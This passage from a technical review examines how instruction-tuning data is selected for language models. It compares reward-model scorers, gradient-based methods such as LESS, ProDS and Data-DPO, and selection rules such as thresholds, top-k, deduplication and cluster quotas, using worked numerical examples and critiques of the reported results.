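| Full paragraph on banks (preferred) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| One vague line on banks (rejected) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

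Both scorers have perfect pairwise accuracy, with a loss of 0.127 on the first comparison and 0.201 on the second. But Scorer A ranks the paragraph on banks above both translations, while Scorer B ranks even the wrong translation above the paragraph. A selector that can keep only one example would make opposite choices with the two scorers, and we couldn't determine from any label which choice was right.

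Selectors use scores to rank examples that annotators never compared. Huang's pipeline first ranks questions across images and keeps the top 30%. For each remaining image, it chooses the best of three answers to the same question, which is safe, but it then ranks the winning answers across images and again keeps the top 30%. The restaurant question sets that scored 7.5 and 8.6 would both rank above the street questions that scored 4.3 and 4.8, although no student ever compared a restaurant question with a street question. Each restaurant entry is also a set of five questions, while each street entry is a single question, so the gap could come from the format.

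Du and colleagues apply one cut-off to every request, 0.0 for Alpaca and 1.0 for a larger mixture of datasets. But zero has no special meaning when a scorer is trained only on differences between scores. The 0.0 cut-off narrowly excludes an answer that scored −0.006. The request was to assign a task to the design team, and the answer was that the task had been assigned to them. It is hard to see how a text-only model could have done better, so the low score may reflect the request more than the answer.

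MoDS discards a pair with a low reward as poor in quality, whereas Li's difficulty measure in CrowdSelect ranks a request higher when its average reward is low, treating the low reward as a sign that the request is challenging. Both interpretations are reasonable, since the score alone doesn't distinguish a request that is hard from one that is badly written or one whose topic the reward model happens to score low.

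### What could justify ranking across requests

The best defence of comparing scores across requests is that a neural network can't fit a separate constant for each request, because it uses the same weights for all of them. If labellers prefer correct, clear answers whatever the request, the network should learn to reward correctness and clarity in general, and those rewards can carry over to comparisons across requests. I think this is why such scorers work at all outside their training comparisons. But the value of a quality can depend on the request. Detail, for example, is worth more in an answer about banks than in a translation of two words. Features that both sides of every comparison share, such as the topic or the language, also cancel out of the difference in scores, so the labels give no direct information about how to weigh them.

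Fixed targets are another way to put all requests on one scale. If the targets are 1 for expert rewrites and 0 for originals, as CaR's labels suggest, adding a constant to one request's scores raises the loss. But these targets treat all rewrites as equally good, which is defensible given that the experts aimed for 95 points, and all originals as equally bad, which is doubtful because some had much worse faults than others.

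DEITA's scorers also learn fixed numbers, but ChatGPT chose those numbers by comparing versions of the same seed. An easy request and a hard one could each produce six versions scored from 1 to 6, so a 3 in one set may not mean the same as a 3 in the other. Liu, Zeng and colleagues score a conversation by adding up the scores of its turns, so many middling turns can outrank one excellent exchange.

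Song and colleagues have a neater solution, though perhaps not an intentional one. Their labels compare each pool answer with LLaMA 2 7B's answer to the same request. Because "beat LLaMA 2 7B" means roughly the same thing for every request, answers to different requests can be compared. However, a mediocre answer can still win on a topic where LLaMA 2 7B is weak.

Two of CrowdSelect's three measures, separability and stability, avoid the problem. Adding a constant to all 19 scores for a request changes neither their variance nor their order, so these two measures stay the same, while difficulty shifts by the full amount. The training results loosely fit this argument. Li and colleagues tuned four small models on data chosen by each measure and tested them on two benchmarks. Difficulty came last on both benchmarks for three of the models, but first on both for the fourth. This isn't a clean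 test, because the margins were often small and the measures differ in other ways too.

Cleaner tests are possible:

- Ask people to compare instruction pairs from different requests, and report the scorer's accuracy on these comparisons separately. Neither CaR's accuracy tests nor Huang's include such comparisons.
- Train the same scorer several times from different random starting points. If the rankings within requests agree but the rankings across requests don't, the labels have left the latter open. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the runs could share a bias.
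- Score several answers to each of many requests, then subtract each request's average. Selecting by the adjusted scores and by the raw ones, and training a model on each subset, would show whether the differences between requests carry useful information.

Labels that compare responses to different requests would also help in training. If all the other labels compare responses to the same request, then in principle one reliable comparison linking each request to the rest is enough to put all the scores on a common scale. A network that generalises well should need far fewer of these links. But people may have no firm opinion on whether a translation or a paragraph on banks makes the better training example.

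### What pairwise accuracy says about training value

Accuracy figures from different projects aren't directly comparable, because they depend on how hard the test pairs are to judge. CaR's test pairs included only rewrites that differed clearly from the originals, while Align2LLaVA's scorers had to distinguish between several candidates that capable models wrote for the same image. CaR's 84% and Align2LLaVA's 65% could therefore come from similarly good scorers.

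A scorer with low accuracy can still make a useful filter, because errors on individual examples partly average out over thousands of them. Suppose a scorer correctly ranks 65% of pairs drawn at random from the whole pool, and that quality and scores are jointly normal. The correlation between score and quality is then about 0.45. Keeping the top 30% by score would raise average quality by about 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for a perfect scorer. But this calculation requires accuracy on pairs from across the pool, and Huang's 65% is accuracy within images.

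A scorer that is accurate on one kind of data may not be accurate on another. Ge and colleagues applied CaR to Alpaca-GPT4, a version of the pool with better answers from GPT-4, and models trained on the selected pairs did worse than models trained on the full dataset. The scorer had been trained to tell expert rewrites from the output of a much weaker model, and they suspect it could hardly tell good pairs from bad ones in Alpaca-GPT4. Two larger Qwen models used as judges also struggled, giving full marks to more than 1,800 of 2,000 of these pairs.

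Ge's team tested whether data with higher scores trains better models. They took three subsets of about 9,000 Alpaca pairs each, one chosen by ChatGPT's ratings, one by their first scorer and one by their final scorer. They tuned LLaMA 7B on each subset and found that performance was generally consistent with the subset's average score. However, two unrelated rankings of three subsets have a one-in-six chance of matching exactly. The averages also all came from the final scorer, so the subset it had chosen was bound to have the highest one.

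In another experiment, they trained models on the top 1,000 pairs, the top 2,000, and so on up to 42,000. Performance generally declined as lower-scoring pairs were added. This suggests that the scores reflect how useful a pair is for training, but the subsets also grew in size, and each contained all the smaller ones. Training on separate bands of equal size, such as the best thousand, the next thousand and a thousand from the middle, would isolate the effect of the score.

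Huang and colleagues compared two scorers of different accuracy, CLIP and the reward models. On a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, the trained model scored 40.4 when the pipeline used CLIP and 50.2 when it used the reward models. But the 50.2 includes a later step in which a language model rewrites the selected examples, and filtering with the reward models alone gave 42.9. If the CLIP version skipped the rewriting, better filtering accounts for only 2.5 points of the 9.8-point difference.

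Even a perfectly accurate scorer would not measure how much an example adds to training. It judges each pair separately, so a thousand near-copies of one excellent answer can all score highly, although the last adds almost nothing new. The score also ignores what the model already knows. For example, "Good luck" is an equally good translation of "Bonne chance" whether the model being tuned has never seen French or already translates it fluently.

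## Scoring examples by their effect on the model being trained

Preference scores don't account for what the model being trained has already learned, so several selectors are instead designed to measure how much that model would gain from each instruction pair. Most of them use loss, the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the tokens of an answer. A lower loss means the model assigns those tokens higher probabilities on average.

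### Predicting the loss with a formula

In *Instruction Mining*, Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023) judged a dataset by tuning a model on it and measuring the model's loss on good answers to new requests. This takes a training run for every dataset, so they looked for a formula to predict the loss.

They mixed Alpaca, OpenAssistant, Stack Exchange and wikiHow examples in random proportions to make 129 datasets of 1,000 pairs each. They tuned LLaMA 2 7B on each one and measured its loss on GPT-4's answers to 80 requests. They then calculated nine features of each dataset, such as answer length and the average score from an OpenAssistant reward model, and fitted a linear regression. The version they chose uses four features:

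log loss ≈ 0.0274 − 0.0078 × reward − 0.3212 × naturalness − 0.1520 × coherence + 0.4421 × understandability

The last three features come from UniEval, an automatic text evaluator. The formula explains 52% of the variation in loss. Its reward term is statistically significant but small. Average reward ranged from about 0.1 to 3.0 across the mixtures, and moving across that whole range changes the predicted loss by only about 2%. Oddly, more understandable answers predict a higher loss. Cao and colleagues suspect this is because UniEval scored translation examples unreliably. Understandability and naturalness are also strongly correlated across the datasets, so their separate coefficients are hard to interpret.

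To select data, Cao's team applied the formula to single pairs. This was risky, because a relationship between averages over 1,000 pairs need not hold for individual ones. Even so, the 1,000 pairs the formula picked from a pool of 100,000 gave a loss of 0.711 on MT-Bench requests, compared with 0.746 for 1,000 random pairs. When the team dropped the reward score and refitted the formula, the loss rose to 0.762, the highest from removing any one feature. On their other test set, dropping understandability raised the loss just as much as dropping the reward score. So a score learned from human preferences seems to contain some information about training value.

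The lower loss didn't lead to better benchmark results when the training sets were the same size. A model tuned on 10,000 selected pairs averaged 58.65 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.74 for one tuned on 10,000 random pairs. Cao and colleagues suggest that loss reflects how well a model interacts with people, while the benchmarks mostly test question answering.

The formula is also the same for every model. Using it lowered the loss of LLaMA 1 7B from 0.844 to 0.798, but lowered the loss of LLaMA 2 7B only from 0.8631 to 0.8624 when that model was tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection* (2026) addresses this by learning the weight of each feature separately for each task and base model. It reports that training on 30% of the examples performs comparably to training on the full dataset.

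### Comparing gradients

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, replaced such features with gradients. An example's gradient lists how fast its loss would rise as each of the model's weights increases, so training on the example moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one should also lower the loss on the other. To a first approximation:

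change in target loss ≈ −(step size) × (target gradient · candidate gradient)

Suppose a made-up model has two weights, the step size is 0.1, and the gradient of a target example is (2, 1). A candidate with gradient (1, 1) has a dot product of 3 with the target gradient, so training on it should lower the target loss by 0.3. A candidate with gradient (1, −3) has a dot product of −1, so training on it should raise the target loss by 0.1.

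The targets in LESS are a few solved examples of the skill the developer wants. Xia's team used 285 for MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), 9 for TyDiQA (questions about passages in nine languages) and 69 for BBH (reasoning tasks). They first tuned the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes and saved a copy after each. They then calculated the step that Adam, the usual training algorithm, would take for every example in the pool, and compressed each step to 8,192 numbers.

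They compared these steps with the target gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths. Short answers tend to have larger gradients, so a plain dot product would select too many of them. (The expert and student labels described earlier tend to favour long answers, so the two kinds of scorer can have opposite biases.) Finally, they added up the similarities over the four copies and kept the 5% of pairs that scored highest for any subtask.

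In one example from the LESS paper, for a Bengali question about a passage, methods that match words or internal representations picked Bengali texts for unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS picked an English example of answering a question from a passage.

Nearly all of the gain over random selection depended on the first tuning stage, or warm-up. Llama 2 7B averaged 49.3 on the three benchmarks with the warm-up, 46.2 without it, and 46.0 with random selection. The 7B model's gradients also worked about as well for other models as those models' own gradients. Llama 2 13B averaged 54.0 on data chosen with the 7B model's gradients and 53.1 on data chosen with its own. For Mistral 7B, which comes from another company, both averages were about 59.4. A LESS score depends on both the model and the task, but the task seems to matter more here, which complicates the idea that an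 example's value depends on the model being trained.

Xia and colleagues also concede that a lower loss doesn't always mean better answers, and that LESS, like a reward model, doesn't give duplicates lower scores.

### Adding preferences to the gradients

LESS moves a model towards one reference answer for each target request. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProDS*, wanted to move it towards better answers and away from worse ones. Their method has five steps:

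1. Warm up. They tune the model on a random 5% of the pool. They then train it with DPO on preference pairs, again equal in number to 5% of the pool. In each pair, the pool's answer counts as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. GPT-4 first removes cases where the two answers agree.
2. Label preferences for the target. Two models tuned on different data, A and B, answer a small set of requests from the target test, and GPT-4 scores the answers.
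3. Find the direction of improvement. DPO applies the pairwise loss to changes in log-probability: loss = −log σ(β × (change for preferred answer − change for rejected answer)). The changes are relative to a frozen copy of the model, and β is a constant. The gradient of this loss shows how to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.
4. Compare. They calculate the cosine similarity between this gradient and the ordinary training gradient of each example in the pool. If it is high, learning to imitate the example should also move the model towards the better answers.
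5. Combine two directions. Model A's answer always takes the "preferred" place in the pair. Where it was really the better answer, the gradient points towards improvement, and where it was worse, towards deterioration. If *P* is an example's similarity to the first direction and *N* its similarity to the second, its score is λP − (1 − λ)N, with a separate weight λ for each example.

The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. Every selector kept 5% of the pool of about 270,000 pairs that Xia's team used. The random baseline also comes from Xia's team.

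| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
| Random | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| ProDS | 50.8 | 56.6 | 43.1 |
| LESS, gradients from a 1B model | 47.2 | 49.7 | 41.9 |
| ProDS, gradients from a 1B model | 45.2 | 50.7 | 42.9 |

ProDS beat training on the whole pool only on TyDiQA, though it came very close on BBH with a twentieth of the data. Its leads over LESS on MMLU and TyDiQA, 0.6 and 0.4 points, are about as large as the standard deviations between repeated LESS runs (0.5 and 0.7). The 1.6-point lead on BBH is more convincing. Guo's team probably copied the LESS figures in the fourth row from Xia's paper, since they match to the decimal, so small differences in set-up may also have contributed to ProDS's leads.

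With gradients from a 1B model, ProDS did worse than random selection on two of the three benchmarks. Guo and colleagues conclude from other experiments, on Alpaca, that a small model can select data for a larger one, but the results on these three benchmarks suggest that whether this works depends on the task.

The benchmark results also have little to do with human preference. For MMLU, the preferred answer was the correct option and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. For TyDiQA and BBH, the preferred answer was the reference answer and the rejected answer was a wrong answer from the model. The gain on BBH is therefore evidence that contrasting right answers with wrong ones helps.

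GPT-4's preferences guided selection only in the Alpaca experiments. In those experiments, Llama 2 7B tuned on a selected 10% of the pool got a winning score of 1.14 against the full-data model on the WizardLM test requests. GPT-4 also judged this comparison, so the data was selected to match the preferences of the model that judged the result. The wins, ties and losses add up to all 218 test requests, so the final comparison also appears to include the 36 requests that guided the selection.

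Guo's team tested whether ProDS had merely learned a preference for length, since GPT-4's preferred answers on this test were 7% shorter. They replaced the selected examples with the longest answers in Alpaca, keeping the same mix of 18 categories, such as writing and law. The winning score of a 1B model fell only from 1.056 to 1.028. The team takes this to mean that ProDS captures more than length. But it could also mean that the choice of examples within each category hardly mattered, and the mix of categories was close to Alpaca's.

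### Whether ProDS needs its annealing step

Guo's team set the weights λ by simulated annealing. This search method makes random changes, keeps the ones that help, and sometimes accepts one that doesn't in order to escape a poor solution. It suits problems with many misleading local optima, but the printed objective has none. It maximises the total score over all the examples:

Σ [λP − (1 − λ)N] = Σ [λ(P + N) − N]

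Each λ appears only in its own term, which is linear in λ. If λ must lie between 0 and 1, no search is needed, because the best value is 1 when *P* + *N* is positive and 0 when it is negative. Each example's score is then the larger of *P* and −*N*. Without limits on λ, the total can grow without bound. The printed algorithm draws the starting values from between 0 and 1 but doesn't keep later values in that range.

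The exact solution would also defeat the method's purpose. If an example has *P* = 0.3 and *N* = 0.9, it resembles deterioration much more than improvement, but the best λ is 1, which removes the penalty entirely and gives a score of 0.3.

In practice, the printed algorithm would hardly approach this solution. It takes only about 90 steps, each of which randomly changes all 52,002 weights for Alpaca at once, so the final weights would still be largely random. Two identical examples with *P* = 0.3 and *N* = 0.1 would score 0.26 and −0.02 if their weights happened to be 0.9 and 0.2.

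Guo and colleagues report that annealing helped. In a test with a 1B model, the winning score was 1.06 with annealing and 0.94 with fixed, equal weights. With 218 comparisons, each score has a margin of error of about 0.10, so much of the gap may be due to chance. Their code may also differ from the algorithm printed in the paper.

The benefit of a separate negative direction is doubtful for a similar reason. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers exactly reverses the direction of the DPO gradient, so subtracting the similarity to a swapped pair is the same as adding the similarity to the correctly ordered one. With equal weights, the two-direction method should therefore rank examples much as a single set of correctly ordered pairs would. Guo's team got 0.94 with two directions and 0.83 with the single set, and they attribute the difference to the extra negative information. But the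 swapped pairs add no information, so noise or details of the weighting are likelier explanations.

### Data-DPO and the "preferences" of a model

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-DPO*, do without a target task and look for examples that the model learns quickly. One of their pools is Vision-Flan, about 186,000 examples involving images. They select from it as follows:

1. Sample. They sort the pool into 2,000 clusters of similar requests and take a varied 5% from each.
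2. Try one update. They draw a batch of 1,024 sampled examples, record the loss on each, make a single training update on the batch, and record the losses again. They then discard the update and start again from the original model, for 16 rounds in all.
3. Turn the losses into "preferences". An example's gain is log(loss before ÷ loss after), which they then standardise within the batch. If one example's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and another's from 2.0 to 1.8, the gains are 0.22 and 0.11, and the first counts as preferred. One batch yields 523,776 such comparisons.
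4. Train a scorer. A small network learns from these comparisons and then scores the whole pool. Despite the method's name, its DPO objective reduces to the ordinary pairwise loss.
5. Select. They pick examples one at a time by adding up this score, a quality rating from a Qwen model, and a bonus for differing from the examples already chosen.

The "preferences" in step 3 record only which example's loss fell faster in the model being trained, so they don't reflect the judgment of a person or of a model standing in for one. A bad example can easily rank above a good one. Alpaca's placeholder for "no output", for instance, would probably rank very high, since a model can learn to produce it almost immediately. The method also measures how much an update helps with the examples in the batch, whereas LESS estimates how much an example helps with other examples.

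The comparisons have one advantage over the expert and student labels. They pair examples whose requests differ, which gives the scorer direct information about how to rank across requests, although the ranking is by speed of learning instead of quality.

Sun's team tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on the selected data and divided its score on each benchmark by the full-data model's score. These ratios averaged 100.76% with 5% of the pool, 102.63% with 10% and 102.70% with 15%. Random selection averaged 92.96%, 95.30% and 93.82% at the same sizes.

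The selected data clearly beats random selection, but its lead over the whole pool is less clear. At 5%, the model did worse than the full-data model on 8 of the 13 benchmark scores. Its score on AI2D, a test about diagrams, fell from 52.14 to 41.48. Its score on InfoVQA, a test about infographics, rose from 15.53 to 21.25, which counts as a 37% gain because the starting score was low. Without InfoVQA, the average would be 97.8% of full-data performance. A larger model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, reached only about 94% at all three budgets.

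Sun and colleagues also tested each part of the final score separately, with 10% of Vision-Flan:

| Basis for selection | Share of full-data performance |
|---|---|
| Random | 95.30% |
| Model "preference" | 92.33% |
| Quality | 98.96% |
| Diversity | 95.12% |
| "Preference" and quality | 93.25% |
| "Preference" and diversity | 99.26% |
| Quality and diversity | 100.21% |
| All three | 102.63% |

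Used alone, the model's "preference" did worse than random selection, and adding it to quality-based selection made the results worse. Sun's team think it concentrates on a narrow range of easy examples. It helped only in combination with the diversity bonus, raising the score for quality and diversity together by 2.4 points. That gain may be real, but the random baseline moved by more than two points between budgets, and the tables don't report the spread across repeated runs. The quality rating, a stand-in for human judgement, looks more dependable.

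When the team took the losses from a copy of the model already warmed up on a random 5% of the pool, this method's performance at the 5% budget dropped from 100.76% to 93.17%. Xia's team found the opposite with LESS, but the two methods measure different things. This method measures speed of learning, which may change a lot once the model has picked up the basic format of the answers, while LESS may need a model that has already learned that format.

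### When fit and preference agree or conflict

Human preference and training value probably agree most when a model has had little tuning, because it has not yet learned to give the clear, complete answers that people like. Once it has, the examples people prefer are less likely to be the ones that improve it most.

Human preference and benefit to the model being trained can conflict when the best answer is hard for that model to imitate. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) collected answers to each request from several models and kept the one to which the model being trained assigned the highest probability. Training on these answers beat training on the strongest model's answers by up to 13.8 percentage points, averaged across benchmarks. Readers would presumably have preferred the strongest model's answers in many of these cases.

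Researchers disagree on what makes an example fit a model. Data-DPO favours examples that the model learns quickly, whereas Self-Filter keeps the hardest ones. *Your Vision-Language Model Itself Is a Strong Filter* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes Self-Filter, which trains a small scoring network alongside the model to weight each example's loss. Training lowers the weights of examples with a high loss, and Self-Filter then selects the examples with the lowest weights.

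With the best version of Self-Filter, a model trained on 25,000 of 158,000 examples scored 38.48 on MMBench, a test of image understanding, compared with 23.97 when trained on all of them. But a model trained on 25,000 random examples scored 30.67, so almost half of the improvement did not depend on how the examples were chosen. In another version, removing the rule that penalises similar examples cut the score from 30.58 to 24.66, well below random selection. As with Data-DPO, selecting examples by the model's signal worked poorly without a rule that forced some variety.

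Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, measured how much putting an example in the prompt helps a model with related requests. Harder examples tended to help less, which is another reason to doubt that the hardest examples are best.

One way to reconcile the two ideas is to let people define the goal and use the model to find examples that serve it. ProDS does this, except that its labels come from GPT-4 and answer keys rather than people. *DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines the model's own probabilities with human preference labels. It calculates how much more often each token appears in preferred answers than in rejected ones, multiplies this by the model's average log-probability for the token, and adds up the results. It then keeps the 5% of examples with the lowest totals, where the model's wording is furthest from what people preferred. With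 DPO training, the average score from a separate reward model rose from 57.72 to 61.60. But *DEFT* also adds the same total to the training objective, so filtering accounts for only part of the gain. The method also filters preference pairs rather than instruction pairs.

### What the methods cost

| Method | Pool size | Computing, in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| InstructMining | 100,000 | About 260 to fit the formula, then 20 to score the pool |
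| LESS | 270,000 | 48 for gradients, plus the warm-up |
| ProDS | 270,000 | 14 for warm-up and 20 for gradients, plus GPT-4's labels |
| Data-DPO | 98,572 | 19 |

These figures are only roughly comparable because the teams used different graphics processors and models. The 260-hour figure is an estimate based on a run by Cao's team that took 15 minutes on eight processors for 1,000 pairs. Calculating gradients probably requires less computation in ProDS than in LESS, because ProDS uses one saved copy of the model instead of four.

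Selection doesn't necessarily save computing. Cao's team needed about 180 GPU-hours to tune a model on 90,000 pairs, so fitting their formula took more computing than training once on nearly the whole pool. The formula saves computing only if developers reuse it. Once LESS has the gradients for a pool, it can select data for a new task in under a minute, but it needs new gradients for each new pool. Data-DPO has to repeat its trial updates for each new model because it selects data to suit that model. A scorer trained on human labels, such as CaR's, requires most of its work at the start, and developers can then use the same scores for any model.

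## Turning scores into a subset

Once every instruction pair has a score, a selection rule decides which pairs to keep. The same scores can produce very different subsets, as a made-up pool of five pairs shows:

| Request | Cluster | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Compare commercial and investment banks | Finance | 0.95 |
| Explain how commercial and investment banks differ | Finance | 0.94 |
| Explain what a credit union does | Finance | 0.90 |
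| Write a letter of complaint to a landlord | Writing | 0.85 |
| Translate "Bonne chance" | Translation | 0.60 |

- A fixed threshold of 0.8 keeps the first four pairs.
- Top-k selection keeps the *k* highest scores. With *k* = 3, it keeps only finance.
- A quota of one pair per cluster keeps the bank comparison, the letter and the translation.
- Greedy addition goes down the list and skips any pair too similar to one it has already kept. With three places to fill, it takes the bank comparison, skips its near-copy, and takes the credit union and the letter.

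### Thresholds and top-k

With a threshold, the size of the subset depends on how the scores are distributed. AlpaGasus's threshold of 4.5 kept about 9,000 pairs, or 17% of the pool. According to Ge and colleagues, a threshold of 4.0 would have kept about 39,000, which is 75%. Top-k selection fixes the size in advance, but it selects k pairs even if fewer than k are good. It also needs a way to break ties when the scores are coarse. With AlpaGasus's ratings, selecting 20,000 pairs would have meant choosing about 11,000 of the 30,000 between the two thresholds.

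In Align2LLaVA, Huang and colleagues applied top-k selection twice, keeping the top 30% of examples by question score and then the top 30% of those by answer score. This cut 158,000 examples to about 14,000, or 9%. For requests for a plain description, they skipped the first stage and kept the top 9% by answer score. This exception works as a quota, because descriptions keep their share of the data regardless of how they score against other examples.

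Selecting in two stages is different from ranking by a combined score. Two-stage selection drops a question just outside the top 30%, however good its answers are, but keeps a pair that narrowly passes both stages. That makes sense if a good answer can't make up for a bad question.

### Why the highest scores overstate quality

Suppose 1,000 answers all deserve a 3, and a scorer adds or subtracts 1 at random. The answers that get a 4 are no better than those that get a 2. Answers in a real pool differ in quality, so choosing high scores helps, but it also picks answers that the scorer happened to overrate.

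The size of the effect depends on the scorer's accuracy. If quality and score follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation *r*, the scorer ranks two random examples correctly with probability

p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This works because the difference in quality between two examples and the difference in their scores also have correlation *r*, and the formula gives the chance that both differences have the same sign. For the answer scorer of Huang and colleagues, *p* is 65.1%, so *r* = sin(0.151π), or about 0.46. Measured in standard deviations from the pool's average, the expected quality of an example is then only 0.46 times its score:

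| Share kept | Average score of the kept examples | Their average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 1.16 | 0.53 |
| Top 9% | 1.80 | 0.82 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.22 |

So the top 9% of examples score 1.8 standard deviations above average, but their actual quality is about 0.8 above. Stricter selection still raises quality, but it also widens the gap between scored and actual quality.

These figures describe an idealised case, and Align2LLaVA differs from it in several ways. Its 9% subset comes from two scorers. The question scorer's accuracy of 60.6% implies a correlation of about 0.33, so keeping the top 30% of questions would raise their average quality by about 0.38 standard deviations. The answers would gain about 0.53, plus something from choosing the best of three answers to each question. The accuracy figures come from comparisons within images, and accuracy across images could be higher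 or lower. Real scores may not be normally distributed, especially at the extremes. The errors may not be random, and a scorer that overrates long answers will select too many of them.

Two conclusions follow even if the exact numbers are wrong. First, the average score of a selected subset is poor evidence of its quality when the same scorer did the selecting. Fresh human labels on a sample of the kept pairs would be much better evidence. Second, choosing a more varied subset lowers quality less than the drop in score suggests. With a correlation of 0.46, accepting an average score half a standard deviation lower reduces quality by less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

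### Skipping duplicates and favouring rare examples

In DEITA, Liu and colleagues select examples greedily. They go through the pool from the highest score down and add an example only if its embedding is far enough from those already in the subset. They stop when the subset reaches its budget or the pool runs out.

They also tested the diversity filter separately from the quality and complexity scores, using it to choose 6,000 examples and grading the tuned model on MT-Bench. With their better pool, the model scored 6.17 using the filter and 5.82 using random selection. With the weaker pool, it scored 4.68 and 4.34. However, in their tests of the other scores, they report a random baseline of 4.93 for the weaker pool, which is higher than the filtered result. If the two baselines are separate random draws in the same set-up, chance affected the weaker pool's score more than the filter did.

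Duplicates should do the most harm when the budget is small, because each one takes up a larger share of it. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) supports this with a greedy selector that balances an example's relevance to the target task against what it adds to the subset. The paper compares it with LESS, which takes the top-k examples by gradient similarity. On MMLU, the greedy selector led by only 0.9% when both used 5% of the pool. At 0.5%, about 1,350 examples, LESS lost 5.0% and the greedy selector lost 3.2%, which implies a gap of about 2.7%.

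DS2 favours rare examples instead of rejecting similar ones. For each example, Pang and colleagues calculate the average cosine similarity between its embedding and those of its nearest neighbours. Lower similarity gives a higher rarity score, which they call the long-tail score. They then sort the pool by corrected quality rating and use rarity only to order examples with the same rating. If 6,000 examples were rated 5 and 30,000 were rated 4, a budget of 10,000 would cover all the 5s, however common, and the 4,000 rarest 4s. Rarity would affect which 5s were selected only if there were more of them than the budget allowed.

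Putting quality first is sensible, because an example can be rare simply because it is garbled. When Pang's team ignored quality and trained a 3B model on either the 10,000 rarest or the 10,000 most typical examples of a dataset, the average over five benchmarks depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | Most typical | Rarest |
|---|---|---|
| Flan | 43.9 | 46.3 |
| WizardLM | 43.5 | 42.4 |
| Alpaca | 44.0 | 41.7 |

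Much of the drop in score came from the multilingual test TyDiQA, where training on the rarest Alpaca examples gave 39.5 and training on the most typical gave 48.4. Without that test, the rarest WizardLM examples would have come out slightly ahead. Rarity also compares an example only with its neighbours in the pool and, unlike DEITA's rule, doesn't check what the subset already contains.

### What CaR's clusters added

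CaR combines top-k selection with a small quota. Ge and colleagues convert each pair in Alpaca into a vector of 384 numbers, compress the vectors, and group them with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of *k* cluster centres and moves the centres until the groups settle. They set the number of clusters by a rule of thumb:

k = √(n/2) = √(52,002/2) ≈ 161

They then take the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs in the whole pool, add the best pair from each cluster, and remove duplicates.

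This gives 1,000 + 161 = 1,161 pairs before duplicates are removed. The final set seems to have had about 1,017 pairs, which is the size of the random set that Ge's team used for comparison and matches their statement that CaR keeps 1.96% of Alpaca. If so, about 144 of the 161 cluster winners were already in the top 1,000, and the cluster step added only about 17 pairs. Ge's team doesn't report this overlap, so it is inferred from the set sizes.

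The 17 added pairs would all come from clusters with no pair in the top 1,000, because a cluster with any pair there must also have its best pair there. A random draw of 1,000 pairs from 161 equally large clusters would miss fewer than one cluster on average. Missing 17 suggests that the scorer gives low scores to some kinds of request, although some of those clusters may just be small.

Ge and colleagues report that adding the cluster winners improved on the top 1,000 alone, and they credit the gain to diversity. The winners added only 17 pairs, less than 2% of the training set, so the improvement could easily be noise. The 17 pairs could still have made the difference, since each could be the only example of its kind. To find out, one could train several models with these pairs and several with the next 17 by score instead.

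Their other diversity experiment is more informative because it changes the whole subset. They built three sets of 160 pairs, taking the best four from each of 40 clusters, the best two from each of 80, or the best one from each of 160. The winning scores are against the reference answers of two test sets:

| Clusters × pairs from each | Vicuna, 80 requests | Self-Instruct, 252 requests |
|---|---|---|
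| 40 × 4 | 0.625 | 1.226 |
| 80 × 2 | 0.600 | 1.290 |
| 160 × 1 | 0.688 | 1.365 |

On Self-Instruct, the score rises with the number of clusters. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.10, so the total rise of 0.139 is suggestive but not conclusive. On Vicuna, the middle set did worst, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

Ge's team concede that they couldn't hold quality exactly constant, but the differences in quality probably don't explain the result. If four small clusters merge into one, the four best pairs in the merged cluster score at least as well on average as the best pair from each small cluster. The most varied set therefore probably had slightly lower quality scores, yet it did best.

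Relying more on clusters didn't always help. In an early version of the method, Ge and colleagues dropped the overall top 1,000 and took only the best 10, 20 or 30 pairs from each of the 161 clusters. Models trained on these sets got winning scores of 1.230, 1.167 and 1.111 against the full-data model on Self-Instruct, while CaR got 1.310. On Vicuna, the best of the three got 1.375 and CaR got 1.475. Ge and colleagues blame the lower-quality pairs included under large quotas. The quota sets were also larger than CaR's, with up to 4,830 pairs, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of size.

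### Fixing the shares in advance

CaR takes one pair from each cluster whether the cluster is large or small. Other methods set quotas in proportion to size. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) gives the usual formula, for a budget of *M* pairs from a pool of *N*:

quota for a cluster = round(M × cluster size / N)

With a budget of 1,000 and a pool of 50,000, a cluster of 2,500 pairs contributes its 50 highest-scoring pairs. The quotas are meant to keep the selection from concentrating in a few dense regions of the pool, as it could with a single ranking. *OnceSelect* (2026) uses proportional quotas for image data, but fills them with examples that differ from one another and on which a small model's predictions are uncertain.

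Using proportional quotas assumes that the pool already has the right mix. *CLIVO* (2026) instead learns how much of each type of content to include for a given target. With 100,000 image examples, the learned quotas averaged 69.20 over four targets, with examples chosen at random within each cluster. ICONS, a selector that ranks individual examples, averaged 67.65 on its own and 69.59 when it filled the same quotas. Random choice within the quotas would have given 1.55 points of that 1.94-point improvement. In this case, deciding how much of each type to keep mattered more than picking the best examples of each type.

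People can also set the shares by type of task. Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, built a pipeline that keeps task proportions fixed:

1. A small classifier sorts the pool into seven types of task: mathematics, coding, generation, reasoning, brainstorming, factual questions and extraction.
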